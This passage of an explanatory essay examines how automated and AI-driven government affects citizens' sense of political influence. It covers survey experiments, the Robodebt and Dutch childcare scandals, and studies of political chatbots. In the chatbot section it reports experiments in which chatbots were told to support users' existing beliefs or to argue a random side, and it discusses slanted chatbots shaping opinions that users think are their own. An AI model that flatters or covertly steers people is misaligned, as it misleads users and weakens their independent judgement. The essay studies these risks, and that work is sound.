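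Most readers of the risk versions (between 65.6% and 70.5%) also wanted the state to use less AI. Among those who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more AI (the same figure as above, but for a different question), compared with 23% of those who read about the benefits. The state this last group had just imagined already used AI on every case, and some of them may have thought that was enough, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean they were disappointed.

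### How much of this is about AI?

The largest effects in this experiment are the hardest to interpret because the descriptions of human officials contained nothing as grave as the risk paragraphs. They did mention that tax officials make mistakes because the work is tedious, that welfare applicants wait for weeks, and that tired or biased judges treat similar defendants differently. But no participant read about a tax office without computers whose officials refuse to give reasons, ignore objections and have lost the only colleague who understood the rules. Such an office might make people feel just as powerless. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise of 1.2 to 1.3 points came from AI and how much came from reading about an agency that nobody controls.

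Some of the wording was also leading. The contestability text about tax included the complaint that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and the next page had a question about whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect people's lives. Respondents also answered questions about "this country" just after imagining a system in "your country", so some may have been describing the imaginary country. The 81.6% figure does show that people think, reasonably, that a state has lost control if it cannot check or replace its own software, but it is a poor guide to how powerless British people would feel if such software were introduced.

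The experiment also cannot rank the three risks. In a pre-test with 301 other people, Wuttke and colleagues found that each text raised the worry it was meant to raise, but also raised the other two. The dependency text increased agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 1.57 points, and the contestability text increased it by almost as much, 1.31 points. Respondents seem to have read the three texts as versions of the same negative story, which would explain why the results were nearly identical.

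The smaller effect of the benefits-only version is more credible. That version mentioned no drawbacks of AI, while the text about human officials described several faults. If reading about faults makes people feel less in control, the comparison favoured AI, yet people who read about AI still felt a greater loss of control. The difference of 0.36 points is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is more than a quarter of the full effect of the dependency text.

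In the pre-test, the benefits-only version made people more likely to think that the government depended on AI (by 0.81 points) and that its decisions were difficult to scrutinise (by 0.36 points), although it mentioned neither subject. It had no detectable effect on whether they thought they could challenge an unfair decision. These readers' discomfort may therefore come mainly from the thought of a state relying on something that few people understand. The pre-test included only 301 people, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

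The effect also varied by policy area, at 0.43 points for bail, 0.35 for tax and 0.23 for welfare, where it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The hypotheses that Wuttke and colleagues published before collecting data included no prediction about benefits and perceived control, so researchers need to replicate the finding. A new experiment could also include a version in which a private company handles the tax returns. If that caused the same unease, people would be reacting to an unfamiliar arrangement and not to AI in particular.

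The rise in trust is less informative because the study compares slow, error-prone officials with an AI system that has no faults, and one of the two trust statements is about "quick" decisions. Any reform that sped up refunds might have raised trust as much.

Prolific's users are volunteers, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the wider population, although random assignment still makes the comparisons among these volunteers fair. The statements about control also don't measure external efficacy. A voter could believe that the country is losing control of its government and still expect a helpful reply from her own member of parliament.

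In the tax example, people who read the benefits-only text felt they had less control over government decisions because software had taken over a clerical check. But nothing in the text reduced anyone's actual influence. Citizens never had a say in whether an official noticed a misplaced decimal point, and elections, parliament and tax law were all unchanged.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues see their results as part of a longer process they call "failure by success". In their account, a government introduces AI for routine work. The service improves, people trust the government more, and the government extends AI to further tasks and lets experienced staff go. Eventually something goes wrong, and the public discovers that nobody can explain the system, do without it or easily overturn its decisions. The problem is by then hard to fix because the early success led the government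 to rely on AI.

The story is plausible, and the experiment fits its beginning and end, with the benefits-only version representing the early years and the risk versions the later ones. But different people read the different versions, all on the same day, so no one experienced the change from one stage to the other. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not survey people of the future.

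For the theory's prediction to come true, the risks must also materialise and the public must learn about them. Whether they materialise depends on choices a government can still make, such as keeping enough auditors to check the software. People who never have a tax assessment go wrong may never find out that nobody is handling appeals, so their trust could stay high while their ability to challenge the state shrinks. That would be worse than the outcome the theory predicts, because public anger might prompt the government to fix the problem.

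However, the early unease might fade as people get used to government AI. People now let software guide their cars and screen their mail without feeling governed by anonymous forces, and AI in the tax office may come to seem equally ordinary. Only surveys that follow the same people for years, as their own government adopts AI, could show whether this happens.

### A say, a fair process and a good result

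People can object to AI in government because it leaves them without a say, because they find the procedure unfair, or because they expect bad decisions. Political scientists link these objections to three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is the extent to which a decision responds to what citizens want and lets them take part. Throughput legitimacy is the fairness and openness of the procedure, and output legitimacy is the quality of the result.

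Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich measured all three in an experiment in April 2019, which they published the following year. They asked 572 members of a German volunteer panel to read about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. In one version EU politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third the AI made proposals that politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same chart of the same budget. On a five-point scale, the two versions with AI compared with politicians alone as follows:

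| What people judged | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens had a say | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput: the process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: the decision would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: respondents accepted the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

In Starke and Lünich's study, people liked an identical budget less when AI had drawn it up alone. The researchers had expected people to judge AI's output favourably, since computers are often thought of as objective. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), correctly summarises the study as finding that legitimacy was higher when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. But people still felt they had less of a say when politicians passed the AI's proposals than when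 politicians worked without AI.

These results bear on political efficacy because the input questions are similar to the standard ones. Respondents judged whether "people like me could influence the decision-making process" and whether people like them could voice their opinions in it. The score was already low when politicians decided alone, at 1.90 out of 5, and AI lowered it further. The respondents were more educated than the general public and had volunteered to answer surveys.

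Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used the same measures for a more local decision, where to put wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. In the AI version, software proposed sites using technical data and information about how far local people would accept turbines, and a regional authority approved them. Input legitimacy was again lower with AI, by 0.23 points, and the other measures showed no clear difference. The survey took place in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

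The comparison did not isolate the effect of AI, because in the version without it, a citizens' council chose the sites before the authority approved them. A council where residents debate should give people more sense of having a say than a data set does, so it is surprising that the gap was so small. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think the gap might be smaller if AI were compared with ordinary planning procedures. It may also matter that local opinion entered the AI version only as data, since residents may suspect that this is a poor substitute for asking them directly.

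The lack of a difference in fairness and results should also be read with caution, because many readers of the wind-power texts may not have thought of the AI as very important. On average, they rated technology's role in the decision at about 3.6 out of 5 with AI and 3.2 without it, compared with 4.2 and 2.1 in the EU experiment. Their opinion of wind power was a far better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than how the decision was made.

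Half of these respondents also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister that described energy as a weapon. Some theorists would expect a threat to national security to make people more tolerant of unusual ways of making decisions. The quotation made no detectable difference, perhaps because Russia's war in Ukraine had already put energy on everyone's mind.

Together, the two German experiments used better-chosen questions than the British one and support a narrower conclusion: AI that advises elected or appointed decision-makers can seem as fair and effective as the alternative while leaving people with a weaker sense of having a say. The EU study is the stronger evidence for this because it did not compare AI with a citizens' council.

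### Does human oversight help?

The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge. In the EU experiment, using AI alone lowered both input legitimacy and fairness. Adding the politicians' approval reversed nearly half of the loss in legitimacy and apparently all of the loss in fairness. Readers were told only that politicians had passed the AI's proposals, so they could imagine a careful debate. In the British experiment, the contestability text also had an official signing every decision, but readers learned that the officials had no time to check anything, and the signatures did not reassure them.

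*Balancing automation and discretion* (2026) used a more realistic setting. Its 43 participants renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a kiosk that seemed automatic but that a researcher secretly controlled. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a person decided with advice from AI. The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the groups. This is only weak evidence that the arrangements have similar effects, because a study with about 14 people per group can reliably detect only very large differences, several times the size of the benefits-only effect in the British study.

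The interviews, which were more useful, found that people wanted human oversight that affected decisions and could tell it apart from symbolic oversight. They also wanted to talk to someone before the decision, so that the system would take account of their circumstances, and again afterwards, for help with an appeal. For example, a housing applicant who is sleeping on her sister's sofa may not fit any of the categories on the form, and she would want to explain that to someone before the decision.

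*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, by Horvath, James and colleagues, reports a conjoint experiment on systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits. The features of each system varied at random so that researchers could see how much each one mattered. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, the 2,143 British respondents preferred human involvement but cared more about cost and accuracy. They also worried about human bias, and favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion.

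Accuracy mattered less in a German study. In *Algorithms in the public sector*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) asked 2,661 people about software that predicts burglaries and software that detects skin cancer. Respondents read that the software performed either better or worse, but this affected their acceptance much less than whether they trusted the organisation using it and considered the problem important. The two studies may differ because a conjoint experiment explicitly asks people to weigh accuracy, while people who hear about a single police system rely on their opinion of the police. However, the German study did not randomly assign trust, so its results don't establish that raising trust would raise acceptance.

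Both studies measured acceptance, but people can accept a system that makes them feel powerless. In the British benefits-only condition, trust and the sense of lost control both rose. The finding that human oversight makes AI more acceptable therefore doesn't yet show that oversight restores a sense of control.

### Explanations and appeals

Explanations tend to increase trust in automated decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen tested two forms of openness in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Accessibility meant that outsiders could inspect the algorithm, and explainability meant that the decision came with understandable reasons. Only explainability made the decisions seem more trustworthy. When Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, explanations raised trust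 again, but accessibility also had an effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 experiment in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. It suggested that human involvement and a way to appeal might improve people's views.

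That suggestion remains largely untested. The British contestability text comes closest to a test, but it combined weak appeals with staff cuts, unread files and an anonymous machine. A better experiment would describe the same AI system to all participants, tell a random half that any applicant can have a human official reconsider the case within two weeks, and then ask everyone the standard efficacy questions. If the right to appeal restored the feeling of control, a government could keep the faster service and pay for some reviewers. If it did not, people's unease would come from something that a right to appeal cannot fix.

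Appeals are also limited in what they can address. *Beyond transparency* considers two popular ways of explaining algorithms. One is to open them to inspection, and the other is to tell people what would have changed their result, for instance that an applicant would have qualified with €200 less in monthly income. The article argues that both leave the public dependent on others, despite promising to empower individuals. It calls for explanations that let the public scrutinise how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens.

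The applicant can see from the €200 explanation how she missed the threshold, and she may win an appeal if the agency got her income wrong. But neither the explanation nor an appeal helps her argue that the threshold itself, a collective decision, is too low. For that, she needs to know that thousands of others also narrowly missed qualifying, who set the threshold, and which politician could change it.

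## What do people learn about their influence from dealing with automated government?

Participants in the British experiment on loss of control spent a few minutes reading about imaginary agencies. Someone who gets a real demand for money she doesn't owe may spend years dealing with the agency, and may draw conclusions about government in general from the experience. Policy feedback is the effect of experiencing a government programme on people's later political beliefs and behaviour. Most research on it concerns welfare offices where officials make the decisions, but its subjects had something at stake, unlike those in most experiments with AI.

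### The welfare office as a lesson in politics

In *Lessons of welfare*, Joe Soss (1999) compared clients of two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families, and its caseworkers had broad discretion over clients. Social Security Disability Insurance pays former workers who can no longer work, under more impersonal rules. Clients of both treated their own agency as evidence of how government works in general. AFDC clients tended to learn that speaking up was pointless or risky, and they were more likely than disability clients to think that government doesn't respond to people like them. These lessons may also discourage them from contacting elected officials.

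Australian government research found a similar tendency to generalise. APS Reform's *Barriers and enablers to trust in Australian public services* reports that poor service from one department lowers trust in others, and that people hold politicians responsible for it. When researchers asked directly, though, people could tell the services apart. The finding is also about trust rather than efficacy.

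Soss's two groups differed in more than their programme. Disability insurance covers people with a work record, and a former electrician may have expected officials to listen to him long before he applied. Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009) tried to reduce this selection bias in *From Policy to Polity*, using data on 7,529 parents of young children in 20 large American cities. They compared three programmes for people with low incomes and adjusted for education, income, drug use, criminal convictions and many other differences. By then Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) had replaced AFDC, with stricter work requirements and penalties.

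| Programme | How it treats parents | Odds of voting | Odds of joining a civic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start (preschool) | Invites them onto local councils that help run it | No clear difference | 23% higher |
| Public housing | Applies rules from a distance | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| TANF (cash aid) | Directs, supervises and penalises them | 13% lower | 16% lower |
| TANF, stricter states | The same, with harsher rules | 22% lower | 31% lower |
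| TANF, milder states | The same, with softer rules | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of a group would otherwise vote, 13% lower odds of voting reduce turnout to about 46%, and 22% lower odds reduce it to about 44%.

The comparison between states is the most convincing part because it involves a single programme. The stricter group included Massachusetts as well as Texas, so the stricter states weren't all conservative. The results also contradict the political scientist Lawrence Mead's argument that firm supervision would help welfare recipients become active citizens.

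Some of the voting result can't be an effect of welfare, however. The election was in November 2000, but Bruch and colleagues counted parents as welfare recipients if they reported receiving TANF about one or three years after a birth between 1998 and 2000. Some of them probably went on welfare after the election. The result for civic groups, which is larger, is less affected by this problem because it covers the year before the last interview.

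The survey also did not record what parents believed about government. The idea that they learned a political lesson comes from earlier interviews such as Soss's. Head Start parents may have joined more groups simply because they met other parents there. Commenting on the study in Stanford Social Innovation Review, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven pointed out that welfare recipients are "not just putty shaped by institutions" and also draw on other parts of their lives.

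### Fairer rules, fewer people to talk to

These findings suggest that automation could either strengthen or weaken people's belief that they have influence. Software that applies published rules equally to everyone would remove the caseworker's power to favour or punish, which seems to be what discouraged welfare clients. The nearest human-run equivalent is public housing, where Bruch explained that applicants often didn't have to visit an office at all. That programme had no detectable effect on participation, which would be an improvement for clients of a harsh office.

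A distant programme can even have a good effect if it works well. Bruch and colleagues cite research by Suzanne Mettler on the G.I. Bill, which paid for American veterans' education after the Second World War. Veterans found the programme fair and easy to use, and it made them more active citizens. It was also generous, so good administration can't account for all of its effect.

Many AI systems don't apply rules that a claimant could read. A risk score learned from past cases can be as unpredictable to her as a moody caseworker, and she can't explain herself to it. The lack of contact with officials also matters much more once something goes wrong. A tenant who never meets an official has little to complain about while her rent subsidy arrives on time, but if it stops, she needs somebody who can listen to her and fix the mistake.

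### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on them. The tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the welfare department's software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme relied heavily on this "income averaging" and went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

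Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. The software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she earned nothing. She therefore appears to owe money.

She then had to prove that she didn't owe the money. Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented people with these debts, called this a "reverse onus" and complained that letters from Centrelink, the benefits agency, did not clearly explain the calculation. People searched for payslips and bank statements that were years old, but some never tried. Organisations told a Senate inquiry (Parliament of Australia) that people assumed the department was right and paid without question. One witness thought the loss of human oversight had made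 people even less confident that the system would deal with them.

Those who did appeal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept the loss and keep using the same method on everyone else. People could therefore contest their own debts but not the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first decisions on social security and that the agency alert senior officials to cases raising major legal questions. It also wanted agencies that automate decisions to tell people so, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms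 to independent experts.

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government that took office in 2022 refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

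Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government waited until November 2019 to stop raising debts from averaged income alone. That year Victoria Legal Aid successfully challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts. Before the 2022 election, the Labor Party promised a royal commission, and it set one up after winning. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is twice the A$1.2 billion that ministers originally hoped to recover.

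### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands subsidises childcare by paying parents in advance, and the tax office checks their claims. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases which claims were likely to contain errors. The model scored each claim, partly on whether the parent was a Dutch citizen, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using citizenship in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

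The score only decided whom officials would check. The penalties came from a harsh reading of the law. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her own contribution might have to repay the whole year's subsidy, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also went after groups of parents because of the childcare agency they used, so it is unclear how many victims the model picked out.

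Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some received files with many pages blacked out. Appeals helped even less than in Australia. Parents generally lost because the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL exposed the affair, together with a few persistent members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but later recognised around 40,000 and offered each of them at least €30,000. Rutte's party still won the most seats in the March 2021 election, and he remained prime minister.

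### What the victims concluded

A Ms Boyle told the royal commission about a woman whose Robodebt case had ended. When the pandemic began, the woman feared losing her job but refused to ask Centrelink for help in case it sent her another debt (The New Daily, 2022). A witness before the Senate committee described a loss of trust in government as a whole, asking, "How do you trust a system that treats you like that?" (quoted in the blog post *Robodebt*, 2022).

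This fits what policy feedback theory predicts, but the evidence is testimony, mostly from people with a strong reason to speak. It can't show how many of the 433,000 felt the same way, or whether they later voted or campaigned less than similar people who never received a debt. Much of the testimony is also about trust rather than external efficacy, although the same witness also asked, "How do you fight that?", which is closer to external efficacy.

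Evidence from the Netherlands is no better on this point. National surveys recorded a large fall in trust in the government during 2021, but the country also had lockdowns and its longest coalition talks ever that year.

Some victims became more politically active. The royal commission received 1,099 submissions, according to The New Daily (2023), and well over 100,000 people registered for the class action. Joining a lawsuit takes little effort and may pay, so it doesn't prove much political confidence. Still, it may reflect some collective efficacy, which the standard survey questions would miss.

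Both systems were simple automation that predated today's AI. Robodebt's calculation would fit in a spreadsheet, and the Dutch model produced a basic statistical score. Officials and politicians chose to make people prove their innocence, and to continue after warnings. The software mattered mainly because it let them accuse many people without checking each case carefully. More capable AI might make fewer mistakes like Robodebt's, since it could detect that a student had worked for only half the year. But it could also give her a fluent, personal and wrong explanation of her debt, which would be harder to dispute than a letter with no explanation.

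Courts, journalists and parliaments eventually corrected both schemes, so citizens had more influence than many victims felt they had. But correction took years and depended on people with more resources than a typical benefit claimant. A mother who concluded in 2017 that nothing she said would make a difference underestimated the country's institutions, but she was largely right that her own phone calls wouldn't help.

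There is little comparable evidence about people who have used public services run by modern AI. The kiosk experiment came close to a real encounter, but no participant's housing was at stake. Because agencies often introduce software one region at a time, researchers could run a better study by asking claimants the standard efficacy questions before and after the change, then comparing them with claimants in regions still waiting for it. They should report results separately for people who lost an appeal, because a system that works for 98% of claimants could raise the average score while convincing the other 2% that nobody listens.

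### Does feeling powerless make people less powerful?

If people who feel ignored stop voting, politicians have less reason to listen to them, which may help make the feeling true. Turnout in American presidential elections fell between 1960 and 1980. *The Decline of Electoral Participation in America* (Abramson and Aldrich, 1982) attributes between two-thirds and seven-tenths of that fall to the combined effect of weaker attachment to parties and weaker belief that government responds to citizens (external efficacy). For congressional elections between 1966 and 1978, where the data were poorer, the share was roughly two-fifths to one-half.

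Estimates of this kind are based on what turnout would have been if attitudes had not changed. Suppose that 80% of people who feel heard vote, compared with 60% of people who don't feel heard. If the share who feel heard drops from 70% to 40%, turnout should drop from 74% to 68%. This calculation assumes that feeling heard causes the whole 20-point gap between the groups. If part of the gap is there because people who feel heard are also richer or better educated, the estimated drop in turnout is too large.

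The years since then fit the theory badly. Between 2000 and 2024, the American index of external efficacy fell by more than half, while turnout in presidential elections rose from about 54% to about 64% of eligible citizens. Low efficacy may still have kept some people at home, but fierce competition between the parties, easier postal voting or fear of the other side must have outweighed this effect. A fall in efficacy caused by AI would not necessarily lower turnout either.

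Participation also affects efficacy. Steven Finkel's 1985 study used interviews with the same Americans in 1972, 1974 and 1976 to examine changes within individuals. He found that external efficacy made people more likely to vote and campaign, and that voting and campaigning in turn raised external efficacy. Repeated interviews help establish which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a local party that knocks on someone's door, gets her to vote and leaves her feeling that politicians care.

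With influence in both directions, a bad experience with an automated agency could have a larger effect in the long run than at first. How much larger depends on the strength of the two links. Let *a* be the fall in participation that follows a fall of one unit in efficacy, and *b* the further fall in efficacy that follows a fall of one unit in participation. An initial fall of one unit in efficacy then grows to

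1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the final fall is only about 10% larger than the first one. If both are 0.7, it nearly doubles. Neither number comes from real data, but they show that a loop doesn't have to be a downward spiral.

Some of the best evidence on whether lower participation reduces people's actual influence comes from Australia, which made voting compulsory in federal elections in 1924, when most of its states had no such rule. In a 2013 study of the change in state elections, Anthony Fowler estimated that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and that the added voters changed election results, increasing the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points.

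Compulsory voting also weakens the loop, because Australians who think politicians ignore them mostly vote anyway. Robodebt's victims could not easily drop out of the electorate, and a party that promised to investigate the scheme had some reason to want their votes. Dutch parents were free not to vote. A group that stops voting loses influence even if national turnout holds steady, and people on benefits are the most likely to have dealt with a fraud algorithm. This assumes that governments respond to citizens whose votes they need, but some researchers expect AI to make states need their citizens less.

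## Do chatbots make citizens better able to judge politics for themselves?

Dealing with a benefits office mostly affects external efficacy, people's sense of whether government listens to them. Chatbots are more likely to affect internal efficacy, people's confidence in their own grasp of politics. A tenant who has never understood rent control can now ask a chatbot about it at any hour, as often as she likes, without anyone thinking her slow. She may end up understanding it, merely feeling that she does, or holding an opinion she couldn't defend the next day. The standard survey questions might record the same rise in internal efficacy in each case, so it matters what people can do after using a chatbot as well as how able they feel.

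### How many people ask

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to look up politics or current affairs before the election, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. That figure is probably too high, because when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Of the people who had asked chatbots about politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate, but people who ask because they don't know the answer are poorly placed to judge its accuracy.

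In 2026 most American voters still did not expect to use chatbots to learn about candidates in that year's elections. In a May poll by the firm Change Research, 15% of 1,892 respondents said they were likely to do so, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* The British and American figures don't form a trend, because the British figure measures actual use and the American one expected use. A question about chatbots also misses people who read the AI-written summary above their search results, some of whom may not think of that as using AI.

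### What people learn

Luettgau's team, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed the survey with two experiments. In the first, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, people became more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. The improvement was almost identical with both tools, though chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20.

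In the second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told some chatbots to support whatever the user already believed and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. People learned as much from these as from an ordinary chatbot. This is reassuring about the chatbots of 2024, but the UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, cautions that behaviour changes with each new model and that AI is becoming more persuasive. The experiments also give no reason to think that chatbots inform people better than a search engine would.

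A chatbot did outperform the state's official voter guide in California, where voters decide many laws directly. The 2024 guide to the proposals was 144 pages long. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew its answers from this guide and recruited 1,463 Californians a few weeks before the election. Each person was given one of three proposals, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug offences. Roughly half used the chatbot, and the rest read the guide itself on a web page. Both groups could consult their source while answering five quiz questions, and they earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

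The two groups did equally well on basic questions, whose answers were in the first page or two of the material. On in-depth questions, whose answers were further in, chatbot users got 89% right and guide users got 76%. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to an in-depth question.

These scores show that the chatbot helped people find answers, but not necessarily that it helped them understand the proposal. About 35% of the messages people sent to BallotBot were quiz questions they had copied and pasted. When 1,169 of the participants took another quiz a week later without either source, the advantage had disappeared, and both groups got about 66% right. They also explained their voting intentions equally well, according to an AI system that scored their reasoning.

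Forgetting what a chatbot told her may not matter much to a voter filling in a postal ballot at home, because she can ask again. It matters more if she wants to argue with a neighbour or notice, two years later, that the law isn't doing what its supporters promised.

About one person in seven went back to their source during that week. Those who returned to the chatbot answered more quiz questions correctly than chatbot users who didn't return. Those who returned to the guide gave better reasons for their vote, but scored no better on the quiz. Ash and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help people answer questions about a policy without helping them justify a decision on it. But people chose whether to return, so those who went back to a long official document may have been people who reason carefully anyway.

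BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. In the guide group, 85% of those who answered the final survey said they had voted on their proposal, and the chatbot group's figure was within one percentage point of that. Turnout was already so high that the chatbot had little room to raise it.

### Helping people who don't follow politics

People who already follow politics are the most likely to open a voter guide and are the main users of voting advice applications, which compare a voter's views with the positions of parties or candidates. The political scientists Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez wanted to reach a different group, so they built a voting advice chatbot and tested it on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who belonged to no party. Users told the chatbot which issues they cared about, and it answered using party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

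According to Macdonald (2026), the chatbot improved people's knowledge of where the parties stood by about 13 percentage points on the issues they had chosen and about 4 points on others. It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they planned to vote. The abstract of the team's paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), describes the same pattern across three experiments. One would hope for this from a neutral tool, since people learned about the parties without being pushed towards either. The small effect on preferences may also mean that the parties' positions were not what kept these voters away. Sevi thinks the bitterness of American politics may have put them off.

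*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) makes a larger claim, based on an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used this chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. But people don't always act on such intentions, and BallotBot had no effect on turnout, so this chatbot may not have led more people to vote.

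### Do people feel more competent?

None of these experiments measured internal efficacy. The British ones measured factual beliefs, trust and political opinions. Sevi's team measured knowledge and party preference, and the experiment on the guide for California and Texas measured trust, voting intentions and feelings about opponents.

The BallotBot study came closest, because Ash and colleagues asked people how certain they were of each answer. On average, chatbot users were right more often than guide users but no more certain. They had become better at telling when they were wrong, an improvement in judgement that a survey of internal efficacy would probably miss.

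Ash and colleagues also measured how hard people expected another question to be by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to answer it. Among people who knew little about their proposal beforehand and had just seen their quiz score, guide users wanted about 47 cents and chatbot users about 6 cents less. Among people who had not seen their score, the chatbot made no difference. A chatbot seems able to make politics feel more manageable to beginners, provided they get some evidence of having done well.

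In the German study *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) invited 331 people to talk to a voting advice chatbot in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Beforehand, participants rated their political efficacy, meaning their own ability to take part in politics, on a four-point scale. Those who rated themselves two had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as those who rated themselves four. People at the bottom of the scale did not clearly differ from those at the top.

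The chatbot may therefore have helped people with modest confidence the most. But Zhu and colleagues used efficacy to predict who would feel informed, and did not test whether the chatbot raised efficacy. They had no comparison group, and participants estimated their own gains. The sample was also unusual, since 88% had already used Germany's official voting advice website and most leaned left. The further right people placed themselves, the more likely they were to think the chatbot was biased.

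Ten participants gave longer interviews, which are more informative about judgement. One said the official website only required a click, while the chatbot made her work out "why am I actually for or against it?" Another said the chatbot had not changed their opinion but had made it easier to see where the parties stood. Some participants worried that it just repeated their own views.

*The Power of Conversation* (Balogh, Greene and Luxton, 2026) describes an ongoing experiment with efficacy as an outcome. Participants receive AI-written information about the European Parliament, which most Europeans know little about. Everyone gets the same facts, but the tone is either friendly or neutral, and only some people can ask follow-up questions. The September 2026 conference abstract reports no results. If being able to ask questions raises efficacy, the conversation itself will be the cause,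 since the facts don't differ. That would be an awkward finding, because it would mean a pleasant chat can make people feel more competent without teaching them anything extra.

The survey questions may also need an update. One standard statement in American surveys is that the respondent is as well informed about politics as most people. Someone who uses a chatbot might sincerely agree because he counts the chatbot's knowledge as his own. Researchers could ask each person the question twice, once about politics with the tools they normally use and once without them. A widening gap between the two answers would be a sign of growing dependence.

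### The autonomy paradox

Chris Anderson and Elena Pro, political scientists at the London School of Economics (LSE), argue that relying on such tools can have a downside even when the information is good. Their article starts from the old finding that citizens struggle with political information, use mental shortcuts and find it hard to take part. AI tools seem to help with all of this, but according to the article's abstract (LSE, *The autonomy paradox*, 2026), they also interpret information and put people's views into words, which affects what those views turn out to be. A tool can therefore make it easier to take part in politics while making the user's judgement less independent.

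Anderson and Pro say that the opposite can also happen. A chatbot might help someone work out what she thinks about a new bypass, yet she might be less able to do anything about it, for example because a social media platform's ranking system doesn't show her post to anyone. The outcome depends on the task and on how people use the tool. The LSE summary adds that the deeper danger is losing the "capacity to know if a political opinion is your own", which it distinguishes from manipulation.

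The article offers a framework and research questions, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is. It is also not obvious that people had this capacity before. Most voters have always taken many of their opinions from parents, parties, trade unions or newspapers, and few could say exactly where each one came from.

There are still two reasons to think a chatbot is a different kind of influence. First, a union member knows roughly what her union wants and can take that into account, whereas 62% of the British voters who had asked chatbots about politics thought the answers were politically neutral. Second, most people use chatbots from a handful of companies. If one newspaper slants its account of a tax proposal, its rivals may give different ones, but a slant in a popular chatbot would reach millions of people, each of whom would think she had reached her view herself in a private conversation.

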